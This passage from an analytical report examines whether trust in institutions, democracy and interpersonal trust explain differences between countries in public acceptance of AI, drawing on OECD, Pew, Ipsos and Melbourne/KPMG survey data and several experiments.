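People who scored one point higher on trust had 1.66 times the odds of calling AI good. Odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Odds 1.66 times as high would turn a 65% chance of calling AI good into a chance of about 75%.

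The link was similar for a favourable view of science. The odds were 1.72 times as high for each step from seeing the effects of science as mostly negative, to equally positive and negative, to mostly positive. The link was much weaker for awareness, which Rice and Wu measured by how often people came across science news (odds ratio 1.09).

These scales differ in length, so it is fairer to compare them by standard deviation. People one standard deviation higher in institutional trust were about 6 percentage points more likely to call AI good. The difference was 7 points for views of science and 1.5 points for exposure to science news. Trust therefore mattered about as much as a favourable view of science, and much more than exposure to science news.

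This link is far too weak for trust transfer alone to explain the largest differences between countries. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the more trusting half of people score about one point higher than the less trusting half and are about 10 percentage points more likely to call AI good. Raising the share of trusting people by 50 percentage points would then raise a country's acceptance by about 5 points (0.10 × 50), while the gap between Malaysia and the United States in the Ipsos poll is 32 points. Five survey questions measure trust only roughly, so the true link may be 50% stronger, but that would still produce a gap of only 7 or 8 points.

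Rice and Wu also analysed each economy separately and found a statistically significant link with trust in 17 of the 20. The link was strongest in Japan (odds ratio 2.81) and France (2.27). In India, Taiwan and South Korea, which were among the four economies most favourable to AI, the link was positive but not statistically significant. In India, 84.5% of people called AI good, and they must have included many who distrusted institutions.

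In *How Institutions Shape Social Trust in AI*, Amir (2025) reports that institutions "matter a great deal", based on a survey of 4,000 people in Singapore, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Rice and Wu may have reached a different conclusion because they asked a different kind of question. Amir asked about driverless cars, automated healthcare and personalised financial services, where people's safety or money depends on whoever runs the system. Rice and Wu asked whether AI is good for society, which does not bring any particular institution to mind.

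Another weakness of the trust score is that it combines very different institutions. Trust in business leaders had the strongest link with opinions of AI, while trust in the military had none. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes earlier American research in which people who trusted scientists to develop AI responsibly supported it more. Much of the trust that matters may therefore be trust in the people who build AI. That still counts as trust transfer, but a government could not produce it just by being trustworthy.

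### Whether trust is the cause

People who trust institutions are somewhat more favourable to AI, but trust may not be the reason.

Researchers may have measured the same attitude twice. On regulation, the OECD asked whether the government would regulate new technologies appropriately, and gave AI as the example. The questions about outcomes were whether government agencies would use AI fairly, openly and safely. Answering yes to the question about regulation nearly implies answering yes to the others.

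A separate OECD (2026) regression strengthens this suspicion. It relates 27 opinions about government and politics to trust in the national government. People who were one standard deviation more convinced that the government bases decisions on evidence were 6 percentage points more likely to trust it. The same difference in confidence about technology regulation was linked to a difference of only −0.1 points. So confidence about technology regulation, the opinion that best predicts confidence in government AI, adds almost nothing to a prediction of trust in government. It may reflect views of technology more than views of government.

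Other research has the same problem. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures "trust in government" with three questions about the government's ability to manage and regulate AI.

Optimism could also make people both trust institutions and favour AI. In the OECD's data, people who expected their country to reduce greenhouse gas emissions were confident that government AI would deliver 0.39 more outcomes on average. The OECD suggests that both answers reflect a belief that the government can handle difficult long-term problems. But the emissions answer, like the one about regulation, had no clear independent link with trust in the national government, so it may just reflect general optimism. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale from 0 to 10, which would link all these answers even if the underlying opinions were unrelated.

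Temperament is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Older people trust their national government slightly more than younger people do, yet 41% of those aged 50 or over were very sceptical of government AI, compared with 24% of those under 30, so their answers about AI evidently did not just reflect how they felt about government or life in general. Rice and Wu also adjusted for views of science, which should remove part of the effect of a hopeful outlook, and the link with trust remained.

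The third possibility is reverse causation, in which people who like a technology come to trust the institutions that regulate it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, tested this with three datasets on British attitudes to genetically modified food. They compared a model in which trust in regulators makes people accept the food with one in which acceptance leads to trust, and their results favoured the second. People's trust in the regulators seemed to be one expression of their general feeling about modified food.

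Many survey results are equally consistent with trust increasing acceptance and with acceptance increasing trust. *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage* reports that people who accepted a storage facility had more trust in what the authorities told them about it. The researchers were trying to explain trust, whereas the nuclear studies that support trust transfer used trust to explain acceptance.

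Reverse causation is a serious problem for the OECD's result on regulation and for Pew's finding that people enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it. It is a smaller problem for Rice and Wu's findings, because AI was a minor political issue in most countries in early 2020, and liking AI probably did not lead many people to trust their government or the press.

The OECD warns in *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis* that its regressions on trust do not establish causes, and that trust and opinions of how a country is governed probably influence each other. Siegrist (2021) reviewed research on trust and risk in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concluded that most studies were surveys that provide limited information about causes, and called for more experiments.

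### Experiments that change the institution

In an experiment, researchers can keep the AI system the same and vary the institution behind it. If they randomly assign each person an institution to read about, temperament and earlier opinions of AI cannot explain a consistent difference between the groups.

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues studied 4,198 American adults between November 2021 and January 2022. Each person read that either their local sheriff's office or the FBI, the national investigative agency, was considering an AI tool. The tool would either predict where crime was likely or review cases for signs of misconduct by officers. All the descriptions mentioned concerns about errors and privacy, and some added that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

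People trusted the sheriff's office more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Support for the plan was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff's office, a difference that could be due to chance. Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff's office and 2.76 for the FBI, so people leaned slightly against the tool in both cases. They were also a little more willing to pay higher taxes for the sheriff's tool (0.14 points) and to share their own data to improve it (0.12 points).

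If trust accounted for the whole difference in support, each extra point of trust would add about a quarter of a point of support, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to more than half a point. This result is the clearest evidence that the institution behind an AI system affects how people respond to it, but the difference in support was much smaller than the difference in trust.

The experiment also can't show that trust caused even this small effect, because a sheriff's tool would cover a much smaller area than the FBI's, and some people prefer local control for its own sake. Policing is an unusually controversial use of AI in the United States, so the result may not apply to tax offices or hospitals.

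A broader test would use a more ordinary kind of AI. The AEA RCT Registry (2025), a public register of economics experiments, lists an American study in which people choose between hypothetical AI assistants. The researchers randomly vary each assistant's performance, its monthly fee, and whether its provider is public or private. This design could show how much performance or money people would give up for the provider they prefer.

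The woman with the housing claim accepted the software because she thought the council was competent. But when Schiff and colleagues told people in the policing experiment that an agency lacked the resources and expertise to use its tool fully, it made no detectable difference to their answers. Politics mattered much more. Republicans trusted the sheriff's office 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted it 0.09 points less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so people may have been judging whether the agency was on their side.

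Trust in national governments is also partisan. In the OECD countries, supporters of the governing party are 26 percentage points more likely than other people to trust the national government, and still about 10 points more likely after adjustment for other characteristics and opinions. When a new party takes power, its supporters may become more trusting while the old government's supporters become less so. So even if trust makes individuals more accepting of AI, a change of government could change who accepts it without much changing how many people do.

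## Why trusting countries are not always accepting countries

People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but the OECD found in its 2025 survey that countries where trust is common are not reliably more optimistic.

In seven OECD countries, more than 40% of people express low confidence in their government's use of AI, while the share is unusually low in Korea and Switzerland. Low confidence presumably means being confident of none of the six outcomes the OECD asked about, since 35% of people fall into that group on average. The table also shows the share of people who trust the national government, from the same survey.

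| Country | Trust the national government | View of government AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 62% | Unusually positive |
| Iceland | 59% | Over 40% have low confidence |
| Norway | 57% | Over 40% have low confidence |
| Korea | 51% | Unusually positive |
| Ireland | 44% | Over 40% have low confidence |
| Estonia | 37% | Over 40% have low confidence |
| United Kingdom | 33% | Over 40% have low confidence |
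| Latvia | 27% | Over 40% have low confidence |
| Slovakia | 23% | Over 40% have low confidence |

The sceptical countries cover almost the whole range of trust. Iceland and Norway rank second and third in the survey, after Switzerland, while Latvia and Slovakia are near the bottom. On average, 40% of people in the seven sceptical countries trust their government, the same as the average for all the OECD countries surveyed. Korea and Switzerland both have trusting majorities, as the trust explanation predicts, but two countries are too few to establish a pattern.

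Iceland is the hardest case to explain by trust. The share of Icelanders who trust their government rose from 36% in 2023 to 59% in 2025, and 68% trust their civil service, which would run much of the government's AI. That 68% ties with Finland for the highest level in the survey. Yet Icelanders were still sceptical of government AI in 2025. They may have been even more sceptical before trust rose, but the OECD first asked about government AI in 2025.

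The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit organisation, put the OECD's trust question to Americans in spring 2026. Its report, *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies from around the world*, found that 27% trusted the federal government, the same share as in Latvia. Americans distrust their government and are wary of AI, as the trust explanation would predict, but Norwegians and Icelanders are wary of government AI even though they trust their governments.

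### How both facts can be true

One reason is that the link between trust and optimism among individuals is weak. In the OECD's regression, people who trusted the national government were confident of only about 0.2 to 0.4 more outcomes out of six. The share of trusting people is 39 percentage points higher in Switzerland than in Slovakia. If the two countries differed in nothing else, the average Swiss would be confident of only about 0.08 to 0.16 more outcomes than the average Slovak (0.39 × 0.2 and 0.39 × 0.4). Even if the true link were three times as strong, the gap would be less than half an outcome, so other differences between the countries could easily outweigh it.

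The two links can also point in opposite directions. An equation with two levels, one for people and one for countries, keeps them apart:

attitude = a + b_within × (own trust − country mean) + b_between × (country mean) + error

"Own trust" is one person's trust, and "country mean" is the average trust in that person's country. The individual-level association, b_within, is how much attitudes differ between two people in the same country when one is a point more trusting. The country-level association, b_between, is how much average attitudes differ between two countries when one is a point more trusting on average. The term a is the starting value, and the error covers everything else that affects a person's answer. b_within and b_between need not be equal, or even have the same sign.

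In a hypothetical example, average trust in countries A, B and C is 7, 5 and 3 on the scale from 0 to 10. The attitude is the number of outcomes, out of six, that a person is confident government AI will achieve. If a is 2.7, b_within is 0.2 and b_between is −0.1, someone in country A whose trust is 9 would be confident of 2.7 + 0.2 × (9 − 7) − 0.1 × 7 = 2.4 outcomes. The table gives the results for two people in each country, one who is two points less trusting than the country's average and one who is two points more trusting.

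| Country | Average trust | Less trusting person | More trusting person | Average attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Trust 5, confident of 1.6 | Trust 9, confident of 2.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | Trust 3, confident of 1.8 | Trust 7, confident of 2.6 | 2.2 |
| C | 3 | Trust 1, confident of 2.0 | Trust 5, confident of 2.8 | 2.4 |

In every country, the more trusting person is more optimistic by 0.8 outcomes, yet the most trusting country is the least optimistic. If b_between were zero, the three countries would have the same average attitude, and the more trusting person in each would still be more optimistic by 0.8 outcomes.

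One person in country A and one in country C have the same level of trust, 5, but the person in C is confident of 2.8 outcomes and the person in A of only 1.6. Something about the countries other than these two people's trust must explain the gap, perhaps the quality of online public services or how the press covers AI. The number b_between includes the influence of anything that rises or falls with average trust across countries, so it can be negative even if trust itself never makes anyone less optimistic.

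If the countries differed only in how trusting their people were, the country-level link between trust and acceptance (b_between) would equal the individual-level link (b_within). Average attitudes would then be 0.4 points higher for every two additional points of average trust. If living among good institutions also reassured people who distrust them, b_between would be larger than b_within. A weaker country-level link therefore suggests that something else about trusting countries lowers acceptance. The OECD suggests that people's experience of digital government and cultural attitudes to innovation in public services may both contribute.

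The link between trust and acceptance among individuals may also come partly from differences in temperament and in support for the governing party. Every country has cheerful and gloomy people, and most have supporters and opponents of the government, so these differences can cancel out in a national average and need not make one country more accepting than another.

A researcher who saw only each country's average attitudes in the invented example might conclude that trust makes people sceptical of AI. This conclusion, an example of the ecological fallacy, would be false in all three countries. A researcher who studied only people in country B would find that trust goes with optimism, and might wrongly predict that A, with its higher trust, is more optimistic than B. Combining all six people and ignoring their countries gives a link of 0.08 outcomes per point of trust, which matches neither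 the 0.2 within countries nor the −0.1 between them.

The OECD's regression can't settle why countries differ, because it includes country fixed effects, which give each country its own constant. That constant absorbs everything that people in the country share, including its average level of trust. In the invented example, the constants would be 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and the regression would correctly find a b_within of 0.2. It would find the same 0.2 if the averages were 1, 2 and 5, or if they ran in the opposite order. Fixed effects are still a good way to study individuals, because they prevent differences between countries from distorting the result.

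### Trust to regulate AI

Trust in one's own government to regulate AI explains the differences better than broader institutional trust does. Countries where more people have this trust tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. In the 2025 Ipsos poll that Stanford HAI presents, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI, as did 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand. The share was much lower in Hungary (33%), Japan (32%) and the United States (31%). The average was 54%.

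FlowingData, a data visualisation website, compares these figures with figures on excitement about AI products, quoted from the magazine *Rest of World*, and says the two appear to be related. AI products excited 80% of Indonesians, 79% of Thais and 77% of Malaysians, but only 38% of Americans.

Trust and acceptance match less closely among countries in the middle. South Koreans (46%) were slightly less likely than Germans (49%) to trust their government to regulate AI, yet in Ipsos's 2026 poll, 67% of South Koreans and only 37% of Germans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Trust doesn't necessarily prevent anxiety, either. ISCA, a professional body for accountants in Singapore, notes that 58% of Singaporeans feel anxious about AI despite their exceptionally high trust in the government to regulate it.

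The 2025 Pew Research Center survey shows a similar pattern. People's trust in their own country on AI was highest in India (89%, against a median of 55%) and lowest in Greece (22%). Only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of Greeks.

In the 25 countries covered by Poushter and colleagues, fewer people tend to be mainly concerned about AI where more people trust their country to regulate it. The correlation, calculated from their figures, is about −0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that concern falls in perfect step as trust rises. Where the share of people who trust their country to regulate AI is 10 percentage points higher, the share who are mainly concerned is about 3 points lower on average. The same calculation can be done with other measures of trust, for the countries where they are available.

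| Measure of trust | Countries | Correlation with being mainly concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: own country to regulate AI | 25 | −0.51 |
| The same, without India and Greece | 23 | −0.35 |
| Ipsos, from Stanford HAI: own government to regulate AI | 21 | −0.22 |
| OECD: national government in general (United States from the Partnership for Public Service) | 16 | −0.30 |

All four correlations have the sign that the trust explanation predicts, but only the first is statistically significant by the usual standard, and it depends heavily on two countries, India and Greece. The correlation with the OECD measure of general trust is weaker and comes mostly from South Korea, where trust is fairly high and concern is the lowest in Pew's survey. Without South Korea, it is only about −0.1. The OECD figures cover fewer countries, so a fairer comparison between general trust and trust to regulate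 AI uses the same 16 countries for both. Among those countries, the correlation for Pew's question about regulating AI is −0.35, only slightly stronger than the −0.30 for general trust.

Trust to regulate AI accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation between countries in the share of people who are mainly concerned (0.51² = 0.26). This is the best country-level evidence for the trust explanation, and it isn't negligible, since few single characteristics of a country would likely predict much more.

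### Is the link circular?

If people trust their country to regulate AI partly because they like AI, using that trust to explain acceptance is circular. Pew Research Center found that in 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was largest in Greece, at 35 percentage points.

A defender of the trust explanation can reply that trust in a specific regulator is what should matter. Airline passengers rely on the aviation authority, whatever they think of the tax office or the prime minister. A weak link between general trust and acceptance of AI would then show only that general trust is the wrong measure.

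People in several countries distinguish trust in their government from trust in its ability to regulate. In Ireland, for example, 44% of people trust the national government, slightly more than the OECD average, and at least 60% trust the civil service. But the OECD found that only 30% of the Irish expect the government to regulate new technologies appropriately, well below the average of 42%. That could explain why Ireland is among the countries most sceptical of government use of AI.

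Answers to the same question about new technologies match views of government AI fairly well in the other countries. Confidence in regulation is 60% in Switzerland and 54% in Korea, the two countries with the most positive views of government AI. It is only 33% in Estonia, 28% in Slovakia and 26% in Latvia, which are all sceptical. Norway and Iceland are also less puzzling, since neither is among the five countries where a majority expects good regulation. But the OECD gave AI as the example of a new technology, so this question can be criticised as circular in the same way.

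A more direct test, using Pew's figures, suggests that liking AI is not the only reason people trust their country to regulate it. If it were, Greeks who are excited about AI would be about as trusting as excited people elsewhere. But according to Poushter and colleagues, 51% of Greeks who are mainly excited trust their country to regulate AI, compared with 78% of excited Germans. Excited Greeks are even slightly less trusting than Germans (56%) and Australians (55%) who are mainly concerned about AI.

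In Germany, 70% of people trust their country to regulate AI, compared with 22% in Greece. Differences in feelings about AI account for very little of this gap. Suppose Greeks felt about AI as Germans do, with 29% mainly concerned, 53% equally concerned and excited, and 17% mainly excited. If trust within each of these groups stayed at its current Greek level of 16%, 23% and 51%, the share of all Greeks who trust their country to regulate AI would rise only to about 26%. Circularity may explain much of the link among people in the same country, but it doesn't explain why Germans are so much more trusting than Greeks.

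Comparing countries can give a different result from comparing people within a country, as India shows. India contributes more than any other country to the link between trust and lower concern across countries, because it has the highest trust and almost the lowest concern. Yet it is not among the 19 countries where Pew Research Center found that people excited about AI were more trusting than people concerned about it. This may be because nearly all Indians say they trust their country on AI, which leaves little room for a difference between the two groups.

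A more practical problem is that pollsters disagree about where trust to regulate AI is high. In Argentina, 61% of people told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI, but only 33% told Pew that they trusted their country to do so. In Germany, the figure was lower in the Ipsos poll (49%) than in Pew's (70%). Across the 21 countries that both companies surveyed, the correlation between the two sets of answers is only about 0.3, and it is roughly zero without India and Indonesia.

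The wording ("your country" or "your government") and the type of sample (online or nationally representative) probably both matter, but two measures of the same attitude should agree much better than this. A habit of agreeing with statements may also inflate the link between trust and excitement when both come from the Ipsos poll. This habit has much less influence when trust figures come from Ipsos and concern figures from Pew, and the correlation is then only −0.22. A poor match between the samples could also weaken that correlation, so it doesn't prove that the stronger link is false.

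### Germany, the Netherlands and Australia

Germany, the Netherlands and Australia are a good test of the explanation because they are rich democracies where most people trust their country to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues put the share at 70% in Germany, 68% in the Netherlands and 65% in Australia. If this trust determined how people felt about AI, people in all three countries should be relaxed about it, and to about the same degree.

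The overall pattern in Pew's 25 countries suggests that about 30% of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia should be mainly concerned about AI. The actual share is 29% in Germany and 34% in the Netherlands, but 49% in Australia. That is nearly as high as in the United States, where only 44% of people trust their country to regulate AI. Canada is another exception, since 64% of people there trust their country to regulate AI but 45% are mainly concerned about it.

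Germany fits the narrow version of the trust explanation much better than the general one. Only 35% of Germans trust their national government, so general trust would not have predicted their low concern about AI. But the narrow version fits only their concern, not their enthusiasm. The share of Germans who are mainly excited about AI is 17%, close to the median of 16%, and in the Ipsos poll they were among the least likely to see more benefits than drawbacks. Confidence in a regulator may make people less afraid of AI without giving them a reason to want it.

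Pew's figures can also be used to compare how Australians and Germans who trust their country to regulate AI feel about the technology. Of every 100 Australians, 65 have this trust and 49 are mainly concerned about AI. Of those 49, 55%, or about 27 people, trust their country to regulate it. So about 41% of trusting Australians are mainly concerned (27 ÷ 65). The table repeats this calculation for other countries. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

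| Country | Trust their country to regulate AI | Mainly concerned, among those who trust it | Mainly concerned, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 23% | 43% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 31% | 40% |
| Australia | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| South Korea | 55% | 12% | 21% |
| Greece | 22% | 34% | 51% |

In all five countries, the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI is 9 to 22 percentage points lower among those who trust their country to regulate it. But Australians who trust their country to regulate AI are about as concerned as Germans who don't trust theirs. If all Australians came to trust their country on this, and felt as trusting Australians do now, the share who are mainly concerned would fall from 49% to about 41%, still well above Germany's 29%.

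Greeks have very little trust in their country to regulate AI. If 70% of them trusted it, as in Germany, and trust had its full apparent effect, concern would fall from 47% to about 39%, closing a little under half of the gap with Germany. South Korea fits the pattern least of these countries. Its people have only average trust, but South Koreans who do not trust their country to regulate AI are half as likely to be mainly concerned as Australians who do trust theirs.

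## Why acceptance can be higher where democracy or trust between people is weaker

Differences in how much people trust institutions to regulate AI leave most of the variation between countries unexplained. People in less democratic countries tend to accept AI more, and people tend to trust AI more in countries where they trust each other less. Both findings seem to contradict the idea that good institutions make people comfortable with AI, but the finding on democracy may be consistent with the trust explanation, because many people in undemocratic countries say they trust their governments.

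### How strong the link with democracy is

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares national average attitudes to AI in the 47-country Melbourne/KPMG survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 on their elections, civil liberties, functioning of government, political participation and political culture. The attitudes are acceptance (how far people approve of AI's use), perceived trustworthiness (whether they expect AI systems to be accurate and safe) and trust (whether they are willing to rely on AI or give it information).

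More democratic countries had lower averages on all three measures. The table shows how much lower each average was per additional point in a country's democracy score, before and after adjusting for other differences between the countries. R-squared is the share of the variation between countries that the whole equation accounts for.

| Adjusted for | Acceptance | R-squared for acceptance | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust in AI |
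|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.133 | 0.49 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Sex, age, education and national income | −0.066 | 0.78 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | 0.88 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | 0.92 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

Democracy alone accounts for about half of the variation between countries in acceptance of AI. In Pew's survey, trust to regulate AI accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in concern, though the two surveys asked different questions. After full adjustment, democracy's link with acceptance is only about a third as strong, and its link with trust in AI is no longer statistically significant.

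If one country scores 9 for democracy and another scores 4, the simple comparison predicts that average acceptance will be 0.67 points lower in the more democratic country (5 × 0.133). If the two countries are alike in everything the researchers adjusted for, the predicted gap is 0.23 points (5 × 0.046). Acceptance would fall by that much if 23 of every 100 people chose the next answer down, for example "slightly" instead of "moderately". Kiss and Rosa-García describe the scale as running from 1 to 7, but the acceptance question seems to have had only five answers, which would make 0.23 points a slightly bigger difference relative to the scale. The 0.23-point gap is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the national averages, so it could move a country several places in a ranking.

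### Problems with the comparison

The full equation has ten control variables and only 47 countries, so the estimate for democracy is imprecise. The true figure for acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.01 to −0.08. Adding controls also raises R-squared automatically. Ten columns of random numbers would typically lift it from 0.49 to about 0.60. It actually rose to 0.92, so the controls do contain real information about acceptance.

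Most of that information comes from AI literacy, which here means people's own reports of their knowledge of AI, their skill in using it and whether they have had any training. The same questionnaire also measured their attitudes. If people in some countries tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, those countries will score high on both literacy and acceptance, and adjusting for literacy would remove a false difference in acceptance.

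But literacy may also result from acceptance, since people who like AI use it more and learn more about it. In that case, adjusting for literacy removes part of what the researchers are trying to explain, and the estimate without that adjustment, −0.066, is better than −0.046. We can't tell from the data which of these problems is larger.

The online panels probably make poorer countries look keener on AI than they are, and no adjustment in the table fully corrects for this. Many poorer countries are also less democratic, so some of the link between weaker democracy and higher acceptance could come from who answered the survey.

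Democracy also overlaps with economic development. Average acceptance was 0.51 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Adding the democracy score to the equation cut this gap by 35%, to 0.34 points, and Kiss and Rosa-García put the reduction at 35 to 40% overall. They conclude that democracy partly accounts for the greater acceptance in emerging economies. The same equation also supports the reverse conclusion, that emerging status partly accounts for the link between democracy and acceptance, because including it cuts that link by nearly half, from −0.133 to −0.071. The reduction in the acceptance gap also depends on which countries count as emerging, and was only 29% when the researchers moved Hungary, Poland and Romania to the advanced group.

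In defence of their result, Kiss and Rosa-García ran several other checks:

- They replaced the Democracy Index with scores from Freedom House and V-Dem, two other organisations that rate countries' political systems, and got similar results.
- They used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. Some research suggests that AI itself weakens democracy, but recent AI cannot have affected scores from 2017.
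- They left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which looked like outliers. The link with acceptance became stronger, at −0.168 before adjustment and −0.068 after it.
- They allowed for how individualist or collectivist each country's culture is, in the 42 countries with data. The links with acceptance and perceived trustworthiness remained.

These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on a few unusual countries or on one definition of democracy. But they all use the same survey answers, so they can't rule out errors from the online panels or from differences between countries in how people answer surveys. The link is probably real, but its size is uncertain and may be small.

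### Why people in democracies might be warier

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest three possible reasons, none of which they could test. First, people who have lived for years with unexplained official decisions may get used to them and stop expecting explanations, and so may not mind that an AI system can't give one. Second, people may defer to authority and accept AI because those in charge have adopted it. The third reason comes from system-justification theory in psychology, according to which people are motivated to see the institutions they live under as fair. If they excuse secrecy in government, they may excuse it in AI too.

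If habit is the reason, people in authoritarian countries should care less about whether AI is ethical when deciding whether to accept it. *Ethics First* (Wang and Yu, 2026) provides some evidence from a survey on AI-generated news covering 24,000 people in 24 countries. It separates ethical trust, the belief that AI systems and their developers respect moral and social values, from competence trust, the belief that AI is reliable and effective. It defines acceptance as seeing AI-generated news as a legitimate form of journalism.

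In full democracies, people who scored one point higher on ethical trust scored 0.58 points higher on acceptance. In authoritarian countries the difference was 0.46 points, about 20% smaller. Both figures come from comparing people within the same country, so differences in national averages do not affect them.

The result only weakly supports the idea of habit. Even in authoritarian countries, ethical trust had a much stronger link with acceptance than competence trust did (0.14 across all the countries). Flawed democracies did not differ detectably from full ones, and only five of the 24 countries were authoritarian. The study also measures how closely trust and acceptance go together, not how common acceptance is. People in a country could care a great deal about ethics and still accept AI because they believe it is ethical.

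The evidence on deference is mixed. Flanders and Nungsari grouped countries by their people's values and found that the average rating of AI was highest in a religious and traditional group, even though optimism about science was not especially high there. Traditional values often include respect for authority, so this finding is consistent with deference. But countries with traditional values also differ from secular ones in income and many other ways, which could also explain the higher rating.

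Comparing people within one country avoids that problem, and a study in Israel suggests the opposite. For *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during protests against the right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. The researchers note that respect for authority generally influences people on the right more. Yet right-wing respondents supported the use of AI in government decisions slightly less than those on the centre and left, averaging 2.85 compared with 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 6.

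This result also fits poorly with system justification. The right-wing respondents felt much warmer towards the government, so on this theory they should have been the keenest to defend the system and the most relaxed about AI. But the study measured political ideology, not deference or the wish to defend existing institutions. Israelis could also oppose their government openly, and the psychology of people who can't may be different.

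### Cautious answers and missing criticism

A simpler possibility is that people in authoritarian countries hold much the same views of AI as everyone else but are more careful about expressing them. Where a government promotes AI as a national goal, as China's does, criticising AI to a stranger may feel like criticising the government.

Researchers can use a list experiment to test whether people are hiding their opinion of AI. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "AI will do our country more harm than good". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no one had to say so openly. If only 25% agree when asked directly, some people are hiding their opinion.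 Kiss and Rosa-García relied on direct questions, as did Wang and Yu, so we can't tell from their data how many people did this.

Some indirect evidence suggests that respondents' caution is not the main reason for the link with democracy. The link grew stronger when Kiss and Rosa-García dropped the most authoritarian countries (China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), but it should have weakened if caution were the main reason. Also, 40% of respondents in China told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, so people there don't avoid all negative answers about it.

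Wang and Yu say that pressure to give acceptable answers could have weakened the link between ethical trust and acceptance in less free countries. If so, part of the 20% difference they found between full democracies and authoritarian countries reflects this pressure rather than less concern for ethics in authoritarian countries.

Another possibility is that people answer honestly but have heard little criticism of AI. A free press reports on wrongful arrests and faulty benefit decisions involving AI, while a controlled press may cover mostly new products and national achievements. Testing this explanation requires countries with a free press but little democracy, or the reverse, and there are very few. In Wang and Yu's 24 countries, press freedom and type of government were too closely correlated (about 0.87 in absolute value) for the researchers to separate their effects. Missing criticism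 is therefore a plausible but untested explanation for the link with democracy.

### Weak democracy is not the same as low trust

The Democracy Index measures how a country is governed, while institutional trust is what its people think of the bodies that govern them. A country can hold fair elections and still have a distrustful public, as in Latvia and Slovakia, where the OECD survey found low trust. Conversely, surveys regularly record high trust in government in several authoritarian states, including China and Vietnam.

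One reason may be that people judge governments by different standards. Wang and Yu draw on political research that distinguishes legitimacy based on fair procedures from legitimacy based on results. People in democracies tend to judge a government by whether it followed the rules and listened to them, while people who can't choose their rulers may judge them more by whether incomes rise and services work. People who judge mainly by results could sincerely trust a government that has never won a free election.

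The same pattern may exist in Europe. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which people in flawed democracies trusted government bodies more than people in full democracies did and had a more positive overall attitude to AI, although they were no more trusting of specific AI products. Trust transfer would produce this combination, but eight countries are too few to show that trust in government caused the more positive attitude. The pattern also doesn't hold throughout Europe, since the OECD found that trust was high in Norway and Switzerland and low in Slovakia.

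The link between weaker democracy and acceptance of AI may support the trust explanation. If people in less democratic countries trust their governments more, they may also be more confident that their governments will keep AI under control. This is hard to confirm because questions about the government are much more politically sensitive than questions about AI, so cautious answers probably inflate reported trust in government more than reported acceptance of AI. The link between trust and acceptance among individuals is also too weak to produce large differences between countries. Trust in government could therefore be one reason acceptance tends to be higher in less democratic countries, but it is probably not the main one.

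### Countries where people trust each other less

Interpersonal trust gives a different result from institutional trust. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) compared World Values Survey data on interpersonal trust with the Melbourne/KPMG figures on trust in AI for 38 countries. In countries where more people trusted each other, fewer tended to trust AI (correlation −0.346, p = 0.033). If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

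The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.406, when the study ranked the countries instead of using their exact scores. A regression method that limits the influence of unusual countries also gave a negative result, so the relationship doesn't seem to come from one or two outliers. But it is modest. Interpersonal trust accounts for only about 12% of the variation between countries (0.346²), and with 38 countries the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.60.

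The study concludes that the result supports substitution, in which distrust of humans makes AI more welcome. But democracy could also explain the result. Interpersonal trust tends to be high in rich democracies such as the Nordic countries, and Kiss and Rosa-García found a correlation of −0.69 between democracy and the same measure of trust in AI. If democracy and interpersonal trust had a correlation of just 0.5, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.35 between interpersonal trust and trust in AI (0.5 × −0.69). This is almost exactly what the study found, so interpersonal trust may have no influence of its own. A convincing test of substitution has to compare individuals rather than countries.

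### Do people turn to AI because they distrust people?

Suppose a man needs a building permit and thinks there is a 40% chance that the clerk will want a bribe or favour a relative. He thinks there is a 20% chance that software would treat him unfairly, so he would rather deal with the software. A woman in another town also thinks there is a 20% chance that the software would be unfair, but only a 5% chance that her clerk would be, so she prefers the clerk. He is more accepting of AI than she is, even though they trust it equally.

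Experiments show that people sometimes reason like this. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked 118 participants whether they would want a human manager or an AI system to decide on their job application. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial but that the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, and 77% chose the manager. One participant explained that a machine would not take their charm into account.

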